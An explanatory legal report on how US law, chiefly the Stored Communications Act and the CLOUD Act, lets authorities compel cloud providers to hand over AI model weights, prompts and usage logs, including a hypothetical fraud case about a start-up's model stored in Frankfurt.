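# Compelled Government Access to AI Models and Data Held by Cloud Providers

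## What did the CLOUD Act change, and which AI assets do cloud providers hold?

Compelled government access is the use of a legal order to make a private company hand over information it holds or help the authorities reach it. Most such orders to cloud companies concern emails and customer records. These companies now also run artificial intelligence (AI) models and store them, along with their training data and users' conversations with them. A government that can give orders to a cloud company may therefore be able to access these too.

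The US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018 is central to the debate. Congress wrote it with emails in mind and its text does not mention AI, so any account of how it applies to AI models rests partly on settled law and partly on inference.

### What a cloud provider holds

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The software that runs a model is comparatively easy to obtain or rewrite, so whoever copies the weights can run the model. Copying them also costs little compared with training. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a consumer portable drive.

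When someone obtains a copy of a model's weights, the developer (the company that trained the model and owns the weights) permanently loses control of that copy. The developer can block people who use the model through its website and watch for misuse there, but it can do neither when the copy runs on someone else's machines. Whoever holds the copy can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests. A government that obtains the weights can run the model itself, which gives it more than the information it would get from an email.

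Weights are only one of the AI assets that may sit with a host, meaning the cloud or data-centre company on whose machines a developer stores or runs its models. The others are:

- fine-tuned versions, which are models that a developer or a customer has adapted by further training on its own data;
- training data, which may include licensed text, private documents and personal information;
- prompts and outputs, that is, what users type and what the model answers;
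- usage logs, which record who used a model, when, how much and from which network address.

Who can read these assets depends on how the developer and host divide the work. In the simplest arrangement, the developer rents processors and storage, installs its own software and runs its own service, while the host supplies the building, the hardware and the software that shares the hardware among customers. The developer can read everything, while the host normally sees account records (who pays, which machines are running, how much data moves) but not the contents. Often, only internal rules and access controls keep the host from reading them. If it also keeps the encryption keys, it may well be able to read the disks.

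A host may instead sell another company's model as a managed service. Amazon offers Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, and Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through Azure. The host keeps a copy of the weights on machines it operates, and customers send their prompts to the host. Customers never receive the weights, and the developer often does not see the prompts, although contracts differ. The host's systems have to handle both weights and prompts, at least while the model is producing an answer.

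One company can be both developer and host. Google trains its Gemini models and runs them in its own data centres, so it holds the weights, prompts and logs itself, and an order for them would go directly to Google rather than through an outside host. A company's role depends on the model, though. Google also rents machines to rival developers, and it is only a host for their models.

### The law before 2018

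The CLOUD Act amends the Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress passed in 1986 as part of a wider law on electronic privacy. The SCA applies to two types of provider. An electronic communication service lets users send and receive messages. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network, a description that closely fits cloud rental. It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as data that the SCA covers.

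*Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, divides the SCA into a prohibition and a duty. The prohibition bars providers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone unless a listed exception applies. Providers also may not volunteer non-content records to the US government, but the SCA does not stop them from giving those records to private parties or foreign governments. The duty requires providers to disclose data to US authorities that present the right kind of order, and authorities have to show more to get more revealing data.

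| Data sought | Usual minimum order | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber details, such as name, address and means of payment | Subpoena | No judge approves it beforehand; it must identify the accounts |
| Other records without content | Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts that make the records relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
| Content of communications | Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that a crime took place and that the content is evidence of it |

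The last row describes practice more accurately than it describes the statute. The statute lets authorities get some content with a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order if they notify the customer. This includes messages older than 180 days and material that a remote computing service holds solely for storage or processing. The lawyers Swire and Daskal, in their answers to foreign questions about the CLOUD Act, trace the stricter practice to a 2010 appeals court ruling, *United States v. Warshak*, after which the Justice Department adopted a policy of seeking a warrant for emails and "similar stored content information". A user's conversation with a chatbot looks much like such content, but a training dataset in rented storage is a less clear case.

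### The Microsoft Ireland case

The SCA contained no rule on data that American companies keep abroad. In 2013 federal investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft email account, after a magistrate judge found probable cause that somebody was using it for drug trafficking. The warrant covered whatever was in Microsoft's "possession, custody, or control". Microsoft handed over the account data it kept in the United States, such as the user's name and network address, but refused to produce the emails, which were in a data centre in Dublin.

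Microsoft argued that the SCA had no force outside the United States, though it did not deny that its staff could open the emails from computers inside the country. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company usually stored emails in the data centre closest to where users said they were from when they signed up, so whether a US warrant worked could depend on a user's unverified statement.

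The district court rejected the argument and held Microsoft in civil contempt. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, reversed. It relied on a long-standing presumption that US statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress provides otherwise, and concluded that an SCA warrant could not reach emails stored exclusively on foreign servers. Other federal courts disagreed, so for a while a warrant for data stored abroad could be enforced in Philadelphia but not in New York. Swire and Daskal list five district court decisions from 2017, all about Google accounts, in which judges accepted the government's view that the provider's control over the data mattered, not the server's location.

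The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Congress changed the law before the Court decided it. Justice Department officials had told a House committee in June 2017 that the ruling was doing "substantial harm to public safety", and they proposed a statutory fix. Members introduced bills containing the fix in February 2018. Congress then included the CLOUD Act in a large spending law, which the President signed on 23 March 2018, less than a month after the Supreme Court had heard argument. Investigators obtained a new warrant for the same emails under the amended law, and both sides agreed that it replaced the old one. On 17 April 2018 the Supreme Court declared the dispute moot without deciding which side had been right about the 1986 statute, vacated the lower courts' rulings and sent the case back for dismissal.

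### Section 2713: the place of storage stops mattering

The *CLOUD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2018) fixed this by adding a single sentence to the SCA, as section 2713. It requires both types of provider to meet the SCA's existing obligations "to preserve, backup, or disclose" the contents of communications and any record or other information "pertaining to a customer or subscriber". The duty covers anything within the provider's "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

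A provider can no longer refuse a US warrant because the server is in Dublin. An AI developer that rents storage in Frankfurt from an American host should likewise assume that the server's location does not protect any data covered by the Stored Communications Act (SCA). The warrant's reach still depends on whether the host is subject to US jurisdiction and controls the data.

How much of this was new is disputed. The U.S. Department of Justice says the provision "simply codified" the law and practice from before the 2016 ruling and gave investigators no new authority to acquire data. Swire and Daskal say the answer depends on who would have won in the Supreme Court, and they think the government probably would have. That seems fair, given how the other courts had ruled. Still, the Act did change the law in the Second Circuit as it stood in early 2018, and it took away an argument that providers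 elsewhere had been free to make.

Under the Act, investigators serve an order on the provider, which finds the data and delivers it. The provider can first contest the order in court, on grounds that include conflict with foreign law. The Act is often mistakenly said to give US agencies open access to American companies' servers, but nothing in section 2713 requires a company to give the government a login or a permanent connection.

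The government still needs a warrant, court order or subpoena, and the other error is to think the Act removed that requirement. Section 2713 refers back to "the obligations of this chapter", so the tiers in the table above still apply, and a provider that receives no valid order has nothing to comply with. Daskal (2026) writes in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that the Act changed neither the standards nor the process for compelling data. She and Swire also point out that it amends only criminal procedure. US intelligence agencies work under other statutes, which raise separate concerns.

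These corrections have become a diplomatic matter. *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* (EUalive, 2026) carried a Reuters account of a cable that Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent on 23 November 2026. He told diplomats to rebut "misconceptions" about the Act, and complained that foreign governments were citing it to justify rules that shut out American cloud companies. The US government has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but the statute supports it on the two errors. One objection still stands, which is that a US judge can order an American company to produce data from a European data centre without any European judge taking part. A French official told Reuters that France's certification rules for cloud services exist to prevent seizures outside a European legal framework, a concern that neither correction addresses.

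### Executive agreements: foreign orders to US providers

The other half of the CLOUD Act deals with foreign governments' requests for data held by US providers. The SCA forbids providers to disclose content unless an exception applies, and before the Act no exception covered foreign police, so the SCA worked as a blocking statute. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, gives the example of a British user under investigation for a crime in Britain against a British victim. An American email company that obeyed a UK order for that user's messages would have broken US law.

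Foreign police had to go through a mutual legal assistance treaty instead, under which US officials take the request to a US court. A 2013 US report put the average wait at about ten months. Some governments, frustrated by the delays, considered laws to force companies to store data locally, or harassed and arrested the companies' employees.

Once an executive agreement under the CLOUD Act is in force, the partner country's authorities can send an order directly to a US provider without a US judge or official reviewing the individual request. US authorities can likewise send orders directly to providers in the partner country, because the partner must lift its own blocking laws in return. The agreement only removes the legal obstacle to disclosure. According to guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice, it creates no new rights or obligations for providers, and any duty to comply comes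 from the law of the country that issued the order.

Before an agreement with another country can take effect, the Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, must certify to Congress that the partner's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. No court can review that certification. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement by joint resolution, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Law Enforcement Access to Overseas Data Under the CLOUD Act* (2018). Companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft supported the scheme. Critics objected to the lack of judicial review and warned that a government's conduct can differ from its laws or get worse after certification.

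Each foreign order must also meet conditions that the Act lays down. Among other things, it must:

- concern serious crime, which the Act leaves the two governments to define;
- name a specific person, account, device or other identifier, which rules out bulk collection;
- rest on credible facts, and be open to review by a court or another independent authority;
- not intentionally target a US person or anyone located in the United States.

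The agreement itself cannot require providers to be able to decrypt data, but a partner government may still have the power to require this under its own law.

For AI assets, these conditions probably matter more than the speed of the route. A British order for the chatbot conversations of a named suspect in Manchester would easily meet them. But the Act defines "United States person" to include any corporation incorporated in the United States, so a foreign order for an American developer's own model weights would appear to target a US person, and an executive agreement could not cover it. This is an inference from the Act's wording, and the restriction would not protect a developer incorporated elsewhere that keeps its weights with an American host.

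Only two CLOUD Act agreements are in force. The United Kingdom signed in 2019 and Australia in 2021, and Lawfare reports that the agreements took effect in 2022 and 2024, respectively. Both are nearly as broad as the Act permits, according to CSIS, and cover live interception as well as stored data. Both also restrict the use of disclosed data as evidence in US death penalty cases.

The UK has used its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States heavily. Salgado (2026), in *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs*, cites a Justice Department report to Congress that counted 20,142 UK orders to US providers by October 2024, roughly two years after the agreement took effect. Many were for real-time interception. The United States sent far fewer orders to UK providers, as one would expect, since most large providers are American.

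Talks with the European Union on a CLOUD Act agreement formally began in September 2019. Disagreement within the EU over its own law on electronic evidence delayed them at first, according to CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust*. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) cites unnamed participants in a May 2026 workshop who said the talks had advanced substantially before the change of US administration in 2025 but have since frozen. DFRLab attributes the freeze to politics rather than to any legal or technical obstacle. But the Act refers to agreements with a "foreign government", and Swire and Daskal question whether the EU as a whole qualifies as one. They suggest a framework agreement with the EU, under which each member state would sign its own agreement. Daskal now wants Congress to amend the Act so that the EU can sign directly.

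Canada has been negotiating since 2022 and has no agreement either. The present difficulty is Bill C-22, which would let Canadian ministers require providers to build surveillance capabilities into their systems. Salgado argues that the bill could prevent an agreement, and reports that senior members of Congress gave Canada's public safety minister the same warning in May 2026. Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026) summarises an article by the researcher Kate Robertson, who disagrees. She expects the bill to bring an agreement closer, and the agreement, in her view, could let agencies such as the FBI carry out wiretaps in Canada. Swire and Daskal's reading of the Act suggests that an agreement alone would not allow this, because it would not give US agencies interception powers. When Swire and Daskal wrote, US law did not let judges authorise wiretaps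 outside US territory, so Congress would have to change the law first.

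## Can a US warrant served on a cloud provider reach model weights?

A US warrant can probably reach model weights that a developer keeps in storage or on machines rented from an American host. This is much less certain when the host sells access to the model as its own managed service, and the Stored Communications Act (SCA) does not cover weights that a company keeps in its own data centres. No court appears to have ruled on any of these situations. Pfefferkorn notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that even chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users before courts could apply the statute's definitions to them.

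The government can still reach weights that the SCA does not cover. Investigators could use ordinary criminal procedure, such as a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence that prosecutors can issue without a judge's prior approval. The developer might be worse off, because the SCA also forbids hosts from voluntarily disclosing their customers' content. Without that ban, only contracts and other laws, such as trade secret law, would stop a host from giving the authorities a copy. Whether the SCA covers weights matters most when they are stored abroad, because section 2713 makes the place of storage irrelevant only for data that the SCA covers.

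### The statutory definitions

The SCA takes its basic terms from the federal wiretap law. Section 2510 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions*, describes an electronic communication as "any transfer" of writing, images, data or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means, if it affects interstate or foreign commerce. It excludes phone calls, pagers, tracking devices and bank transfers, none of which matters here. The "contents" of a communication include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that communication". Before 1986 the definition also covered the parties' identities and the fact that they had communicated. Congress removed those words, so a log entry showing that somebody used a model at noon counts as a record rather than content.

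A host that rents machines to anyone who pays clearly counts as a remote computing service under section 2711, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* lists cloud storage among its examples. The service must be offered "to the public", though, so if a company builds an AI data centre for one developer and sells capacity to nobody else, the developer could argue that the company does not serve the public. A landlord that supplies only a building, power and cooling does not provide storage or processing.

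The duty to hand over content held by a remote computing service comes from section 2703, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. Subsection (b) applies to a communication only if:

- the host holds it on behalf of a customer;
- the customer sent it electronically, or computer processing of what the customer sent created it;
- the host holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to that customer, "if the provider is not authorized to access the contents" in order to provide any other service.

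The U.S. Department of Justice says that access under US law depends on whether the provider possesses or controls the data, so a host could not refuse an order simply because the developer owns the weights.

### Uploaded weights

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own machines and uploads the weights to a host's storage. The upload is a transfer of data by wire from a customer, and the host holds the data only to store it. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026), Pell and Salgado, both former federal prosecutors, conclude from the statute's legislative history that nobody has to be at the other end to read the data. Stanford lecture slides quote their conclusion that "a user uploading data for their own use qualifies". Their earlier article, *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (2024), had already said that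 content includes the data a company uploads to the cloud to run its operations.

The best opposing argument is that weights have no "substance, purport, or meaning" in the sense Congress intended. They are a long list of numbers that a reader can learn nothing from, and they function more like a machine than a letter. A judge might therefore hesitate to apply a communications privacy law to them.

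That argument seems weaker than the case for coverage. Congress created the category of remote computing service because businesses were sending data away for storage and processing, including payroll files, which, like model weights, are hardly messages. The statute also refers to communications "held or maintained" on a service, so a file does not stop being a communication once the upload finishes. A better objection is that the host did not receive the weights "by means of electronic transmission" if they reached the data centre on a physical drive, as very large files sometimes do.

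Developers may also not want to win the argument that weights are not content, because prosecutors could then say that weights are "other information pertaining to a subscriber", the catch-all category in section 2703(c). The government can get such information with a section 2703(d) court order, which requires less than probable cause, and it does not have to notify the customer. The category fits weights poorly, because Congress seems to have had account records in mind, but if a court applied it anyway, weights would have less protection than the contents of an email.

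### Weights trained on the host's machines

Many developers never upload finished weights because they train the model on rented machines. The statute covers material "created by means of computer processing" of communications that the customer sent. That clause was written when companies sent out raw figures and got back accounts, but it describes training rather well, because a developer sends code and training data to the host's machines, which process them to produce the weights.

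It does not describe all of training, however, because rented machines may collect web pages directly from other sites or copy a public dataset that the host already keeps, and none of that data comes from the customer. Training a new model also usually starts from random numbers that the machines generate. A developer could therefore argue that its weights are mostly the product of data it never transmitted.

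But the developer sent the code and instructions, and the clause does not say that every input must come from the customer. During training, the machines also repeatedly save copies of the unfinished weights and transfer them over a network to storage. The clause probably still covers weights trained on the provider's machines, though less certainly than uploaded weights. It would be strange if a developer could change the legal status of its finished weights by downloading them and uploading the same file again.

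### Weights behind a managed model service

The statute fits worst when the host sells the model, as Amazon does with Claude. The developer then looks more like a supplier than a customer. The host holds the weights to serve thousands of other businesses, as its contract with the developer allows, so it is hard to argue that it holds them "solely" to provide storage or processing to the developer.

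A California murder case supports this strict reading. The defendant, Adrian Pina, wanted his dead brother's Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram messages, but the companies said the SCA barred them from disclosing content. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the SCA did not cover the companies because of their "ability to access and use their customers' information" for their own business purposes. A host that sells access to a model makes more direct commercial use of the weights than Snap makes of a private message.

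Pell and Salgado think the court was wrong, and their objections supply the best case for covering managed services. They argue that scanning content to place advertisements or find malware is another form of processing, and one could say the same about running a model. They also read the last condition in section 2703(b) to mean that the word "solely" matters only "if" the provider lacks permission to use the content for other services, so a host with wider permission stays within the Act. The grammar allows this reading. But the argument against coverage is better here, because the prosecution would still have to show that the host holds the weights "on behalf of" the developer, which is difficult when the host is selling the model to its own customers.

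The Pina case went to the California Supreme Court, where the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that the SCA protects communications even when a provider also uses them for its own business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) describes a brief from the business lobby making much the same argument. A state court's reading of a federal statute does not bind federal courts, so the question would remain open for most federal warrants however the California courts rule.

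A customer's fine-tuned version of a model is easier to classify. If a business sends its data to a managed service and the host uses it to adapt a model, the business is clearly a customer, and the host creates the new weights by processing the business's data. But many services save only a small file of adjustments to the original model, so a warrant for the business's account might produce a file that investigators could not run without that model.

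### Prompts and outputs

There is a strong case that the SCA covers users' prompts and the model's answers. Pfefferkorn points out that courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end. Search queries and text typed into web forms have qualified as contents, and a prompt is very similar. She considers the model's reply contents too. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel where practitioners agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both of the SCA's provider categories.

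Investigators seem to agree, at least in practice. An agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, and his affidavit cited the SCA. Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template for requesting emails. The FBI also served a warrant on xAI for a suspect's conversations with its chatbot, Grok, but the warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown.

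The main counter-argument is that a chatbot company is a party to its users' conversations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the SCA does not apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. The Justice Department likewise says the SCA does not cover some online shops, although they exchange data with their visitors. A company that trains its models on users' conversations also arguably does not hold those conversations "solely" for storage or processing.

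The training objection can be answered because the "solely" condition applies to remote computing services, and a chatbot company may also be an electronic communication service. For that kind of service, the statutory test is whether content is in "electronic storage", which includes storage for backup. According to Pell and Salgado, the federal appeals courts for the Ninth and Fourth Circuits have held that keeping data so that the user can return to it counts as backup. A saved chat history is kept for that purpose. The objection about parties is also much weaker when the order goes to a cloud host, which stores the conversation but takes no part in it.

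How courts settle these definitions will affect more than criminal warrants, because the same two provider categories also shape a major US foreign intelligence power and international agreements on electronic evidence (Pervaiz, 2026, *The Stored Communications Act at 40*).

### Which order for which data

The type of order depends on the asset and on whether the SCA covers it.

| Asset | If the SCA applies | If it does not |
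|---|---|---|
| A developer's weights held by a host | Warrant in practice; the text also allows a subpoena or section 2703(d) order with notice to the developer | Grand jury subpoena or ordinary search warrant |
| Prompts and outputs | Warrant in practice | Probably still a warrant, on constitutional grounds |
| Records of which model a customer used and how much | Section 2703(d) order | Subpoena |
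| Name, payment details, session times and network address | Subpoena | Subpoena |
| A company's weights in its own data centres | Does not arise | Grand jury subpoena or ordinary search warrant |

Hosted weights may be less protected than their entry suggests, because the practice of getting a warrant rests on a policy the Justice Department adopted after *Warshak*, and nobody has decided whether weights are similar enough to emails to fall under it. If the department concluded that they are not, it could use a subpoena under section 2703(b), as long as it notified the developer first or got permission to delay the notice.

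The Constitution might rule this out. The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, protects companies as well as individuals, and a developer that guards its weights as a trade secret has a good claim to privacy in them. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. McCutcheon (2024) argues that after this ruling the SCA's weaker protection for messages older than 180 days is "impractical at best and unconstitutional at worst". The Court has since decided *Chatrie*, a case about warrants for the data of every phone near a crime scene. Best Lawyers interprets the decision to mean that people do not give up their privacy by handing data to a company to use its service, and argues that the reasoning extends to chatbot prompts. However, both decisions concern individuals' private lives, so they support a chatbot user's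 privacy claim more than a developer's claim over its weights.

Pell and Salgado want Congress to replace the whole scheme with a single warrant rule for content and to define "processing services", a term the current statute does not explain. That definition could also settle the status of managed models.

Some of these orders would create new copies of the weights. Any government agency can ask a host to preserve evidence for 90 days, and renew the request for another 90, without going to a judge. When the government seeks content with a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order, it can also require a backup. The U.S. Code (2018) gives the host two business days to make one, without telling the customer. The government can delay notifying the customer, who has fourteen days after the notice to object in court. Copying makes sense for a mailbox that a suspect might delete, but copying weights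 could create an extra copy that the developer does not know about and has not secured.

### What a warrant for a whole model would have to show

To get a warrant, an investigator must show probable cause linking the weights to a specific crime. The link would be clear if somebody had stolen the weights, or had trained a model specifically to write fraudulent emails. It could also exist when a company is suspected of lying about its model, because the weights would help show what the model really is. It would not be enough that a model is powerful or that an agency would like to study it. Often investigators would not need the weights. To find out what a user asked a chatbot, for example, they would look at the prompts and outputs.

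A warrant must also describe the crime, the information the provider has to disclose and the evidence the government may seize. This requirement, called particularity, is harder to apply to a model than to a mailbox. A warrant for a mailbox can be limited to certain dates or correspondents, but investigators would have to take the whole model, because what it learned from any one document is spread across billions of numbers and no part of the file corresponds to the suspected crime.

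A court would probably reject a developer's argument that this makes any such warrant too broad because it would give the government many abilities unrelated to the case. Federal rules already let agents copy an entire hard drive and search it afterwards, and a court may well treat a model as a single piece of evidence, like a machine used to forge banknotes. A judge could still insist on a narrow description, such as one version of one model in one account, leaving out earlier versions, training data and the developer's other products. The developer could also propose that investigators test the model on the host's machines instead of taking it away, although section 2703 does not oblige them to accept. The section also does not require the government to delete its copy when the case ends.

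Prompts raise the opposite problem, because investigators may search far too many people. In the OpenAI case, they did not know who the suspect was and asked for the account behind a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn warns that if OpenAI can find one such account, it can presumably list everyone who typed the same words. Similar warrants for location data grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored the data and could no longer comply.

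### When the developer is its own host

Google's Gemini weights do not meet the conditions in section 2703(b), which require both a provider and a customer. Google does not hold the weights on behalf of a customer, no customer sent them, and storing its own files is not a service to the public. Google's large public cloud business does not change this, because the conditions apply to the particular data, not to the company as a whole.

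The government would then treat the weights like any other company property. Prosecutors could serve Google with a grand jury subpoena, which requires no probable cause, though a court can cancel one that is unreasonable or oppressive. Agents could also get an ordinary search warrant for a building and copy the files themselves.

An ordinary search warrant does not authorise a search abroad, but a subpoena goes further. Swire and Daskal quote a Justice Department official, Richard Downing, who calls it "well established" that a company present in the United States must produce records it controls, wherever it keeps them. So a grand jury could probably demand that Google produce a copy of its weights from a data centre in Finland without using the SCA or the CLOUD Act.

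The same holds for a developer that rents its machines. Prosecutors who want OpenAI's or Anthropic's weights can subpoena the company itself, which avoids the question of whether weights are "contents" of a "communication". The SCA matters mainly when the government wants weights from the host without going through the developer.

### Asking the customer before the host

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) tells prosecutors to seek data from the enterprise (a company, university, public body or similar organisation) rather than from its cloud provider, "if doing so will not compromise the investigation". Before cloud computing, investigators had to approach the company because the servers stood on its premises. The guidance is meant to preserve that practice, although the law now lets prosecutors go directly to the provider.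 According to Microsoft, the department had already worked this way for some time before it put the policy in writing.

The reasons are mostly practical. The host may have no tools for picking out the relevant data, or may hold only encrypted files. The enterprise knows where its data is, so investigators who go to it are less likely to collect too much, and its lawyers can object to disclosing privileged material. These reasons apply at least as well to weights. A host may see a few hundred large files with uninformative names, and only the developer knows which one is the model it released in March.

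The exceptions are wide, however. Prosecutors may go straight to the host if the enterprise is "principally devoted to criminal conduct". The guidance's example is a small medical practice that appears to exist mainly to defraud Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. They may also do so if they expect the enterprise to refuse or to destroy evidence, if they cannot find anyone there to trust, if its staff could not extract the data, or if contact would endanger a cooperating witness. If the data might be deleted, the guidance suggests asking the host to preserve it before anyone approaches the enterprise.

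Under this policy, prosecutors would normally ask a large AI developer with a legal department for data before going to its cloud provider. But the policy is a set of recommended practices, and section 2703 does not require prosecutors to try the customer first. After Congress passed the CLOUD Act, the department repeated the advice and said the Act had not changed its approach to enterprise data.

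### An example: a start-up's model in Frankfurt

In a hypothetical case, a start-up in Berlin tells its New York investors that it spent six months training its own model to read medical scans. A former employee says the company instead fine-tuned a free, publicly available model over a weekend. The fine-tuned weights are stored in Frankfurt, on servers rented from an American cloud provider. US prosecutors open a fraud investigation.

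Because the start-up is the suspect, the 2017 guidance delays the prosecutors only briefly. They send the host a preservation request, which requires it to keep the files even if the start-up tries to delete them.

Investigators would be wise to start with the provider's records. A subpoena gets them the name on the account, the means of payment and the date service began. A section 2703(d) order gets them the usage records, which show how many processors the start-up rented and for how long. If it rented eight processors for two days, that would cast doubt on the claim of six months of training before anyone obtained the weights.

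The weights could still show whether the start-up's model came from the public one. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's numbers only slightly, so an expert can tell by comparing the two files. That gives the prosecutors probable cause to believe the weights are evidence of fraud. Their warrant should name the account and the version of the model that the start-up showed to investors. It should exclude the conversations of hospitals that use the product, unless the prosecutors can show why they need them.

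The start-up might argue that the SCA does not cover its weights, because its rented machines downloaded the public model directly from another website and the start-up never sent it to the host. The prosecutors would answer, probably successfully, that the start-up did send the code and the medical scans, and that processing these created the fine-tuned version. Section 2713 then makes the server's location irrelevant. Section 2703 lets providers carry out these warrants without an officer present, so the host's staff copy the file and deliver it to the investigators, and no American agent has to enter Germany.

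The start-up may also object that its weights are a trade secret. The U.S. Department of Justice says the United States does not use the SCA to obtain foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American businesses. That assurance concerns motive and does not stop prosecutors from taking a trade secret as evidence of a crime.

If the court instead held that the SCA does not cover the weights, their location in Frankfurt would matter again, because an ordinary search warrant would not authorise a search in Germany. The prosecutors could try serving a grand jury subpoena on the host, relying on the older rule that a company must produce what it controls. The start-up would object that the host is only storing somebody else's property. The prosecutors could also subpoena the start-up itself if it has enough ties to the United States for an American court to have power over it. Otherwise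 they would have to ask Germany for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty.

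## Which cloud companies must obey US orders, and does the data centre's location matter?

The Frankfurt example treated the American cloud provider as a single company. In practice, a local subsidiary may run the European data centre, and some hosts are European companies with only a small business in the United States. In each case, US law requires that a US court have jurisdiction over the company that receives the order and that the company have "possession, custody, or control" of the data. If both conditions hold and the Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers the data, the data centre's location does not matter.

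American cloud companies have to obey US orders wherever their servers are, and they almost certainly have to hand over what their wholly owned foreign subsidiaries hold. A European company that does no business in the United States cannot be compelled. Most of the uncertainty concerns European companies that do some business there.

### Jurisdiction over the company

A court's power over a company depends on the company's ties to the place where the court sits. A 2025 University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry explains the two forms of this power, general and specific jurisdiction. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against the company, so the ties must be lasting and extensive. A company incorporated or based in the United States clearly has such ties. Specific jurisdiction requires weaker ties, but it covers only disputes that arise from or relate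 to what the company did in the United States.

Owning an American subsidiary does not by itself give US courts general jurisdiction over a foreign parent. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), 22 residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker in California over its alleged part in abuses under Argentina's military dictatorship. Daimler's American subsidiary sold cars in California, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The Cologne opinion suggests that having a US branch, rather than a subsidiary, might be enough, but it relies on a 1952 case, decided long before *Daimler*.

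The CLOUD Act did not change these rules. Swire and Daskal add that the United States must have jurisdiction over the crime, and they quote the Justice Department's view that the result depends heavily on the facts. A court is more likely to find jurisdiction the more a company has deliberately directed its business at the United States. The EDPB and EDPS, two EU data protection bodies, read the Act similarly. Their *Initial legal assessment of the impact of the US CLOUD Act* (2019) describes it as covering data that a provider "subject to US jurisdiction" stores abroad.

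### What counts as control

The CLOUD Act does not define "possession, custody, or control". Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire, in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (2020), expect courts to borrow the meaning from the federal rules on evidence in civil and criminal cases, which use the same words. Companies rarely dispute possession and custody, because they either hold the data or they do not. In a 2019 Alaska case, a federal court found that a contractor had possession and custody of a database it ran for the state government. A cloud provider that stores a developer's model weights on its own machines is in much the same position.

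Control becomes the issue when a different company holds the data, usually another member of the same corporate group. Some US courts ask whether the company that received the order has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to do so. Suppose engineers at an American subsidiary can log in to their French parent's storage to repair faults, but have no right to take customers' files. The subsidiary might have control under the practical-ability test but not under the legal-right test.

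Hemmings and colleagues think the two approaches are more compatible than they seem. They place legal control on one scale and day-to-day control on another, and find that complete control of either kind is usually enough and that a moderate amount of both may be too. They offer this as a way to make sense of the cases and do not claim that judges calculate percentages.

How a company uses its access also matters. An American firm hired to manage a British firm's personnel records handles them routinely, so a court could well find that it controls them. A court is much less likely to find control if the contract merely allows the American firm to open a database that it has never opened. By this reasoning, an American contractor that maintains a European host's storage every week is more exposed to US orders than one with an emergency login it has never used.

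Courts also tend to interpret control more broadly when they order a party to the case to produce evidence, because a party has a reason to hide it. Hemmings and colleagues expect courts to do the same for a company under criminal investigation, but to interpret control more narrowly for a service provider that is not otherwise involved. A developer suspected of fraud would therefore gain little by storing its weights in the name of a foreign shell company.

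Control in the US sense is different from being a "controller" under EU data protection law. In EU law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. A cloud host is often only a processor, but it can still have control in the US sense.

### An American parent with a European subsidiary

An American company can direct what its wholly owned European subsidiary does with its data, so Hemmings and colleagues think a US court would almost certainly find that the parent controls that data.

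A March 2025 opinion from the University of Cologne reaches the same conclusion. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht, Germany's interior ministry asked whether US authorities can obtain data when an American company sets up a German subsidiary and runs the cloud in Germany. The opinion became public that December, in redacted form, after a freedom of information request. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reported that it renewed the German debate about using American cloud services for sensitive work.

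The opinion argues that Section 2713 makes the place of storage irrelevant, that US courts have long ordered companies to produce documents they control, even from abroad, and that an American parent controls its subsidiary's documents because it can tell the subsidiary to send them. A court could therefore order the parent to give that instruction, and impose fines or criminal penalties if it refused.

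The last step has the weakest support. The opinion relies on a 1959 ruling about a New York bank, in which the court held that "any officer or agent" who could have a branch's records sent to head office for business reasons had enough control to send them to the government. But a branch is part of the same legal entity as its head office, while a subsidiary is a separate company. The opinion extends the ruling to subsidiaries without citing a case that does so. Hemmings and colleagues provide at least some of the missing support by citing a 1996 Massachusetts decision that defined control to include documents held by a wholly owned, or almost wholly owned, subsidiary.

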